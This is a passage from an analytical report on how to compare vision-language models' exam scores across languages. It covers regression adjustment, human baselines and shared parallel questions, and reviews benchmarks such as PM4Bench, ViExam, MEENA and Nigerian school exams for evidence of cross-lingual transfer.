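The basic equation assumes that the effects add up, so that Telugu lowers a model's performance as much in physics as in history. An evaluator can add terms for combinations of language and subject, but estimating them takes many questions in each combination. The language term also includes everything about a country's exams that the other terms leave out, such as trickier wording or errors in the answer key. If Hindi exams are harder than Dutch ones in every subject, the difference will appear as an effect of Hindi.

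The method also requires languages to share subjects. If a language's only subject appears in no other language, no calculation can separate the difficulty of the language from that of the subject. German and English both have engineering questions, but the German ones come from a radio licence exam and the English ones from GATE, an exam for engineering graduates, so a regression that relies on this overlap would be comparing very different exams.

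Regression is most reliable for differences between models. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the same German questions, and Claude scored 73.7% against Gemini's 52.6%. On the Telugu questions, Claude was 2.3 points behind. An easier or harder exam affects both models, so it can't readily explain why Claude leads by 21 points in one language and trails in another. Claude's lead in German may still come from skill in radio engineering, the only subject the German exam covers, instead of skill in German. Adding a regression term for each combination of model and language would show such differences across the collection, and EuraGovExam's released outputs would allow the same analysis for its five regions.

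### Scaling by human difficulty

When human candidates' results are available, an evaluator can compare the model's score with theirs. If a model scores 75% in one language where candidates average 70%, and 45% in another where they average 40%, it is five points above the candidates in both. The second exam was probably harder, so the 30-point gap between the model's scores is little evidence that it is worse in the second language.

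This assumes that the two groups of candidates are equally able. That isn't true if one exam is a school test that a whole year group takes and the other is a recruitment exam that attracts well-prepared graduates. If graduates average 40%, their exam is very hard, and matching them is a greater achievement than matching schoolchildren at 70%. Candidates can differ even between two school tests. Japan's averages come from middle-school pupils, while Vietnam's come from candidates for the high-school graduation exam, who are about three years older.

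M3Kang is promising here because it includes human performance as a reference, and more than six million people under 18 in over 90 countries take the Kangaroo each year. But the entrants aren't a random sample of pupils. Whole classes may enter in one country, while mostly children who enjoy mathematics may enter in another. PISA's mathematics results could help with a rough correction, but they can't show which pupils chose to enter the contest.

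Human results are also more useful when reported for each question than for the whole exam. If pupils in two countries find the same problem equally hard but a model solves it in only one of the languages, that is good evidence of a language effect. A whole-exam average can hide such cases, because the model may gain marks on other questions that pupils find hard.

### A shared set of parallel questions

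The most direct solution is to add the same questions to every language's native exams. To compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam, testing organisations similarly include some common questions in every version and use the results on these to adjust the rest.

Suppose a model scores 75% on the native exam in language A and 45% on the one in language B, but 70% in A and 62% in B on the shared questions. The eight-point gap on the shared questions suggests that language accounts for about eight points of the 30-point gap on the native exams. The other 22 points probably come from differences between the exams.

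This assumes that the language lowers the model's score by as much on the native questions as on the shared ones. Mathematics problems are the safest to translate, but their texts are short, so they would probably understate the loss on a history question with a long passage. The shared set should therefore include subjects with more reading, such as biology and geography.

Some countries set the same exam in two languages, with official translations that a benchmark builder would find hard to match. Ireland, for example, publishes its school-leaving papers in Irish and English. *IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a parallel benchmark in these two languages, with images and open-ended answers. Bilingual exams are among the best sources of shared questions, although each one covers only two or three languages.

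A shared set of questions can be fairly small because the model answers the same questions in both languages, which removes differences in difficulty. If the result changes between languages on one question in five, 300 questions give a margin of error of about five points. Two different sets of 300 questions would give a margin of nearly eight. Adding a shared set of this size to a project like Kaleidoscope would mean 300 more questions in each of the 18 languages, or 5,400 in all. M3Kang could supply the mathematics questions in many of these languages, so native speakers would mainly have to review existing translations and translate the questions from other subjects.

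## What the results show about abilities carrying over between languages

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model uses knowledge or skills in one language that it learned mainly from data in another. For example, a model that learned to read bar charts almost entirely from English examples can use that skill to answer a Lithuanian question about a bar chart. VLMs depend heavily on transfer in lower-resource languages because developers have few training examples with pictures in those languages.

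### Four ways to lose a mark

The Vietnamese driving question about mopeds and two road signs shows why a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A model could fail it by misreading the Vietnamese letters in the image, misunderstanding the sentence, not knowing Vietnamese traffic rules, or misjudging what the signs show, and each cause needs its own experiment.

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
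|---|---|---|
| Misreads the script | Give the same question as typed text and as an image of the text | The score falls only with the image |
| Misunderstands the language | Give the same typed question and picture in two languages, on a subject without local content | The score falls in the second language |
| Lacks local knowledge | Ask the local question in English as well | The model fails in both languages |
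| Cannot reason about the picture | Replace the picture with an accurate written description | The score rises with the description |

Only the first two failures affect speakers of one language but not English speakers. A model that can't interpret a road sign will fail in English too, and it can't carry over knowledge of Vietnamese traffic law from English data that doesn't contain it.

The experiments don't fully isolate the causes of a model's errors. Errors caused by a poor translation look like failures to understand the language, and when a model fails a local question in both languages, the question may simply be hard.

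### The same questions in ten languages

Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) separated the first two causes in *PM4Bench*, using 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro, the harder English college-level test. GPT-4o translated the wording into nine languages, and two native speakers independently revised each translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose the best of the three versions, which was a human revision more than 99% of the time.

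The team gave 11 models each question twice, once as typed text with a separate picture and once as a single image. Some of the original pictures still contain English labels, but Gao and colleagues found that these labels had little effect.

The table shows how far accuracy fell below English accuracy in the same format, averaged over ten of the models. The last column gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a strong open model, transcribed from the image without error.

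| Language | Drop with typed text | Drop with one image | Exact transcriptions by Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.0 | 5.8 | 79% |
| Czech | 4.3 | 7.0 | 69% |
| Russian | 4.9 | 7.8 | 65% |
| Korean | 4.9 | 10.7 | 67% |
| Serbian | 5.1 | 8.8 | 42% |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 13.8 | 32% |
| Vietnamese | 7.2 | 10.7 | 73% |
| Hungarian | 7.4 | 9.4 | 61% |
| Thai | 8.3 | 15.0 | 15% |

These averages leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking because its results with typed text look faulty. With typed text, it scored 62.5% in English and 38.6% in Chinese, but it scored 51.2% in Chinese when it read the same wording from an image. Reading from an image should not be easier, so a problem with its replies or the scoring is more likely than a real weakness in Chinese.

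With typed text, the ten models averaged 35.6% in English and 5.6 points less in the other languages, so most of their ability carried over, even to Thai. With one image, the average loss grew to 9.9 points, and difficulty reading the script explains most of the increase. The loss grew most in Arabic (by 8.3 points) and Thai (by 6.7). Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 34.3% of the Arabic questions right with typed text and 18.6% from images, while its English score barely changed.

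Gao and colleagues conclude that text recognition is a key factor in the differences between languages. For 10 of the 11 models, transcription accuracy and scores on the image format were strongly correlated across the languages. The correlation is weak evidence on its own, since models probably also understand less of the languages they read badly. Comparing the image and typed-text formats gives much better evidence because the language stays the same. But that comparison also shows that text recognition doesn't explain all of the differences, since models lost points in every language with typed text too.

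The averages probably understate the drops for weak models, because scores near chance have little room to fall. Guessing gets about 10% on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-4o mini scored only 12.4% on the Chinese images.

Larger models were more accurate but not always more even across languages. Gao and colleagues measured unevenness as the standard deviation of a model's ten scores divided by their average. For Qwen2.5-VL, increasing the size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters reduced this figure from 0.114 to 0.047 with typed text, but left it at about 0.21 with images. The extra size seems to have evened out the model's understanding of the languages but not its ability to read them in images.

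### Science questions in six Indian languages

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) reports a similar test in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. It uses 980 English questions, with 400 from MathVista, 400 from the school science set ScienceQA and 180 from MMMU. The program IndicTrans2 translated the wording, and the pictures stayed the same. The models received the questions as typed text, so the test does not measure how well they read these scripts in images.

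All eight models did worse in every Indian language than in English. The table shows the drop in points for the average model and for four of the eight.

| Language | Average of eight models | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-VL 30B | Aya-Vision 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Bengali | 15.6 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Marathi | 16.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 28.8 | 16.9 |
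| Tamil | 19.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Telugu | 20.1 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 28.4 | 30.4 |
| Kannada | 18.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| All six | 17.4 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| All six, without MathVista | 17.9 | 7.1 | −0.2 | 21.9 | 30.5 |

The last row matters because MathVista's scoring was unfair to the Indian languages. On 114 questions, the program compared the model's choice with the text of the correct option, which translation had changed, for example from "6cm" to "6 cm". For the five models that ran on online services, the program could give credit on all 114 questions in English but on only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. Swastik R estimates that this adds as much as 9.2 points to the score drops of those models, which include GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen3-VL.

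Gemma did as well in the Indian languages as in English on the 580 questions that were not from MathVista. This is the study's best evidence that nearly complete transfer is possible, even to languages with far less data than English. Qwen3-VL scored about 22 points lower in the Indian languages than in English on the same questions, so the languages alone can't explain the drop. Google has not published Gemma's training recipe, so nobody outside the company can say what made the difference.

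Aya-Vision 8B was trained for 23 languages, but Hindi is the only one of these six among them. Its accuracy dropped least in Hindi and more than three times as much in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, three Dravidian languages of southern India. Transfer to languages outside its training seems to have been poor. However, 54.3% of its replies in the Dravidian languages had no readable answer, compared with 9.1% in English. When only readable answers are counted, its drop in the Dravidian languages exceeds its drop in the other three by 4.5 points instead of 13.2.

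Two other problems could affect all the drops. A language model checked 300 of the translations and found a major error or omission in 19% of them, but no native speaker has confirmed this. Also, 43.2% of the pictures contain English words, which can help a model that understands English better than the language of the question but can confuse one that has to match a Tamil term with an English label. Swastik R therefore treats the drops as upper limits on the effect of language.

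### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

The Indian audit tested step-by-step reasoning on one model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, by telling it to think before answering, in the language of the question. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points in English, 14.4 in Bengali, 11.4 in Kannada and 9.2 in Hindi. It also fell in Telugu but rose slightly in Marathi and Tamil. In Bengali, Kannada and Hindi, the share of replies without a readable answer rose by 13 to 17 points, which means that much of the loss came from longer replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Among readable answers, accuracy still fell in five of the six Indian languages.

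In PM4Bench, QVQ 72B did much better than Qwen2-VL 72B. Alibaba built QVQ 72B from Qwen2-VL 72B and trained it to reason.

| Average drop from English over nine languages | Qwen2-VL 72B | QVQ 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| One image | 12.6 | 6.0 |

QVQ was also more accurate in English, by 6 points with typed text and 11 with images, so its smaller drop doesn't come from a weaker English score. Gao and colleagues gave reasoning models different instructions and used GPT-4o to extract QVQ's answers, which may have helped it avoid format errors, but a reduction this large is hard to explain by formatting alone.

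One possible reason is that QVQ sometimes reasoned in English about questions in other languages. In a published example, it received a Chinese question about photographs of roads, worked through it in English and answered in Chinese. The model then needs the other language only to understand the question and write the reply. Earlier research on text-only school mathematics found that models did better reasoning in English than in the language of the question. The Indian audit didn't test English reasoning, so its results don't show whether this would have avoided the losses in Bengali and Kannada.

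The results of telling a small model to think in Bengali are therefore weak evidence of what reasoning can do. The PM4Bench result suggests that reasoning models, which are now common, carry their abilities over between languages better than models without reasoning training, but it is based on only one pair of models.

### Reading and seeing in Vietnamese

Dang and colleagues argue that poor reading doesn't explain why models fail ViExam. They asked four closed models to transcribe 210 questions. The average character error rate was 6.7% (the number of characters that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the correct text), and the average word error rate was 9.3%. They conclude that the models must have difficulty combining text and pictures.

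When people corrected o3's transcriptions by hand before it answered, its score rose from 163 to 164 of the 210 questions. This supports the conclusion for o3, but o3 also transcribed most accurately of the four models, with a character error rate of 3.9%. Nobody repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an error rate of 14.5%.

In the second, people also corrected o3's written descriptions of the pictures, and its score rose to 175. o3 therefore lost more marks because of the pictures than because of the main text. But the transcription test excluded figures and tables, and did not measure whether models could read diagram labels or numbers in tables. So some of the 11 extra correct answers may come from better reading of text inside the pictures.

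The conclusion clearly fails for open models. Aya-Vision 8B had a character error rate of 229%, which can exceed 100% because a model can add more text than the page contains. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the most accurate open model on ViExam, had a rate of 10.7%. A model that can't transcribe a question has little chance of answering it, whatever its other abilities.

On Dang and colleagues' 210 matched pairs, the closed models averaged 61.2% on questions with pictures and 70.6% on those without. Both sets are in Vietnamese, so the nine-point gap doesn't reflect a difference between Vietnamese and English. Measuring that difference would require the same pairs in English.

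The gap also depends heavily on the subject. The models averaged 92.1% on the text-only driving questions and 67.5% on ViExam's driving questions with pictures. They can evidently answer many text questions about Vietnamese traffic rules, so for driving, the pictures are probably a bigger obstacle than the language or the local rules. The text-only questions may also be easier, since there are only 35 per subject and their difficulty is only roughly matched.

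Geography shows the opposite pattern, with scores of 66.4% on text-only questions and 72.8% on ViExam's picture questions. Many geography questions include a chart with the numbers a candidate needs, while a text-only question may require the candidate to remember them.

When Dang and colleagues replaced their short Vietnamese instruction with an English one, average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the open models and fell by 1.05 for the closed ones. They suggest that the open models benefit from English because they were trained mostly on it, and that English instructions interfere with the closed models' multilingual training.

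The results for individual models support this only weakly. With English instructions, Llama 4 Maverick gained 13.7 points, while the other open models gained 1.7 on average. Three of the ten open models did worse. Among the closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 5.1 points, and the other three gained 0.3 on average. Most of Gemini's loss came from the driving questions, where its score fell from 71.1% to 52.6%.

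Dang and colleagues contrast Maverick's 73.4% on the English MMMU with its 27.5% on ViExam. Maverick scored 41.2% on ViExam when the instruction was in English, so the language of the instruction accounts for about 30% of that gap. A short instruction's language shouldn't change how much Vietnamese a model understands, but it can change whether the model follows the answer format, so format errors may explain much of Maverick's gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about transfer, but it shows that the language of the instruction can skew a comparison between languages.

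### When the two sets of questions don't match

Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *MEENA (PersianMMMU)*, collected 7,483 Persian school questions with pictures. Most come from Learning Ladder, an Iranian practice platform, and the rest from online sources that include university entrance exams. The English set has 3,067 of these questions, which GPT-4o translated. GPT-4o also rated the translations, and the team kept those that scored at least four out of five.

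| Accuracy with the correct picture | Persian | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 36.8% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 47.4% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.3% | 44.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.5% | 49.4% | 5.9 |

The English set has 3,067 questions, fewer than half as many as the Persian set, and it leaves out questions with Persian text in the picture, which are probably harder for these models. The paper doesn't establish that the Persian scores cover only the questions with an English version, so the differences in scores can't be taken as the effect of asking in Persian.

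Another result suggests that the English and Persian sets differ. Without pictures, GPT-4o answered 40.1% of the English questions correctly but only 29.2% of the Persian ones. This gap could come from worse understanding of Persian or from a larger share of English questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

Some of the difference may come from faulty replies, since Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that it had received no picture for 9.2% of the Persian questions. The models also scored 10 to 19 points higher on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions, and this gap was wider in Persian. That would fit the idea that facts carry over between languages more easily than reasoning does, if the two sets of questions were comparable.

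Ghahroodi and colleagues could fix the comparison without rerunning any model by recalculating the Persian scores on only the 3,067 shared questions. Learning Ladder also records the share of pupils who answered each question correctly, which would show whether the translated questions are easier for people too.

**Nigerian language exams.** Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) found a greater mismatch in *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams*. They gave models images of multiple-choice questions cropped from scanned Nigerian school-leaving papers. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

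| Exam language | Questions | English instructions | Instructions in the exam's language | Fluent students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 269 | 90.3% | 90.3% | not tested |
| Hausa | 76 | 39.5% | 43.4% | 68.0% |
| Yoruba | 378 | 31.7% | 32.8% | 56.0% |
| Igbo | 114 | 27.2% | 28.9% | 52.3% |

According to the study's summary, GPT-4o scored below 40% in the African languages, although it scored 43.4% in Hausa with Hausa instructions. The gap of nearly 60 points between English and Yoruba is between scores on different exams. The Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba questions come from exams in those languages as school subjects, not from translations of the English questions. Such exams test grammar and usage and can also cover literature and customs, so a model could do badly on them and still be able to solve a physics problem in Yoruba.

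The students' results suggest that the exams are also hard. The students were fluent speakers but not language experts, and they got little more than half of the Yoruba and Igbo questions right. Olufemi and colleagues describe the comparison with students as informal, and they have no student scores for the English questions. GPT-4o still scored 23 to 25 points below the students in all three languages, which is better evidence of a weakness in those languages than the gap between its scores there and in English.

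GPT-4o's Igbo score could come from guessing. If the questions have four options, guessing would get about 25% right, and GPT-4o's score of 28.9% on 114 questions has a margin of error of about eight points. Its Yoruba score is above chance by more than the margin of error.

In the study's one comparison on identical questions, GPT-4o's score on the English exam fell from 90.3% to 79.6% when the instructions were in Yoruba. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 55.4% to 39.0%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about one point. The models had to reply in a fixed format with a probability for each option, so some of these losses may come from failing to follow the instructions. The effect of the instructions is far smaller than the gap between the exams.

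The study also cannot separate errors in reading the text from errors in understanding it. The models received the questions as images, and Yoruba uses accents and dots under letters that change the meaning of words. Testing GPT-4o on the same questions as typed text would show whether it lost points because it missed these marks.

### Separating language from local knowledge

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about culture, written by native speakers of 15 African languages from 12 countries. The questions are available as text and speech, with parallel versions in English. Open models gave almost no correct answers when they had to answer open-ended questions about pictures in an African language.

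Such a result could mean that the models don't know the cultures, so the team added control questions meant to test language skill apart from cultural knowledge. The models did significantly worse in the African languages than in English on these questions too. A lack of cultural knowledge therefore can't be the only cause, and poor understanding of the languages also lowers scores, at least for the open models.

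MEENA gives a smaller example of the opposite pattern. Its art questions, which include Persian art, were hard in both languages, with GPT-4o scoring 35.4% in Persian and 37.2% in English. Asking in English barely helped, which suggests that the model either lacked the knowledge or couldn't interpret the pictures. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the art questions use different pictures from the main set.

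### Puzzles with almost no words

The Zambian and Indian primary-school puzzles in Huti and colleagues' benchmark use little language, so a model that fails them probably has trouble with the picture. Of 45 models, Gemini 3 Flash (78%) and Gemini 3 Pro (76%) scored highest in January 2026. The best open model, Kimi K2.5, scored 60%, and several small models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

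The researchers set a minimum score of 94% for classroom use, and even the best models fell well short. They did better with counting and changes of size than with folding, reflection and rotation. A model that can't predict how a folded sheet will look will fail the question whether it is in English, Hindi or Bemba (a Zambian language).

These wordless puzzles are a useful check on other exam results. If a model gets 60% on them, a low score on Telugu geometry diagrams may have little to do with Telugu. But some errors may come from poor images, because the researchers left in flaws from printing and photocopying. The benchmark also has no wordier counterpart, so it can't show how much language would add to the difficulty.

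### Training on more languages

All of these studies test finished models. Training experiments can show more directly what causes transfer, because the researchers control the data.

Baiamonte and colleagues built Multi-PixMo, a training set with 1.1 million images and 2.8 million examples. English makes up 40%, and French, German, Italian and Spanish about 15% each. For 72% of the examples, a large Qwen3-VL model saw only a chart, table or similar image and wrote questions and answers about it in the target language. For the captions, it also received the original English text. Reviewers judged the captions' content correct in 79% of the French examples and 97% of the Spanish ones. People also corrected the answers about counting, because around 40% of them had wrong numbers.

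Researchers trained three models on multilingual data and compared them with versions trained only on English data. Multilingual training consistently improved results on the non-English tests. It also improved results in English, even though English examples made up a smaller share of the training data.

The gain in the other four languages shows that transfer from English alone is incomplete, since otherwise examples in German would have added nothing. The gain in English suggests that transfer also works in the other direction, with German or Italian examples helping a model in English. Alternatively, the multilingual data may have had more varied images, which would help in any language. A test with the same images in both conditions would rule this out.

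All five languages are European, use Latin script and have plenty of text online. The models had probably learned the four non-English languages well from text before they were trained on these images. For a language such as Kannada, the same method would start from a model that is weaker in the language, and the model that writes the examples would also make more mistakes. The team's translated tests are also closer in style to the training data than a native exam would be.

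### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Scores in languages other than English have clearly risen, for example on ViExam's questions. But those questions have no English version, so the rise doesn't show whether the gap with English has changed.

The Indian audit's results for two models from the same family show that a model can improve in English without becoming more even across languages. Qwen3-VL 30B scored 64.9% in English and averaged 40.0% in the six Indian languages, while the older Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 50.3% and 34.8%. The newer model was better in all six languages, except perhaps where the margins are small, but it improved far more in English, so the drop from English to the Indian languages grew from 15.5 to 24.9 points. The older model's English score is too low because 21.3% of its English replies had no readable answer. Without MathVista, where this scoring problem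 was worst, the drop still grew, from 19.2 to 21.9 points.

The results for text-only questions are more encouraging. On the official PISA translations, Claude Opus 4.5 got every English question right and missed only three in Greek. But a gap can shrink because English scores can't rise any further, so it would take harder questions to tell whether the models handle all the languages equally well.

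It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed for questions with pictures. PM4Bench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the Indian audit stopped in March 2026 with GPT-4o as its strongest closed model. Developers have released much stronger models since then. Given the results for QVQ and Gemma, the best current models probably lose only a few points in languages with plenty of text, such as Russian or Hindi. There is much less reason to assume this for Yoruba or Igbo, where the models tested in 2025 scored close to chance.

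Rerunning the existing tests would take relatively few requests. The Indian audit needs 6,860 per model, and the college-level part of PM4Bench needs 34,600 for both formats in all ten languages. Evaluators should correct the audit's MathVista scoring first, because otherwise even a model with no real gap between languages would seem to do worse in Indian languages.
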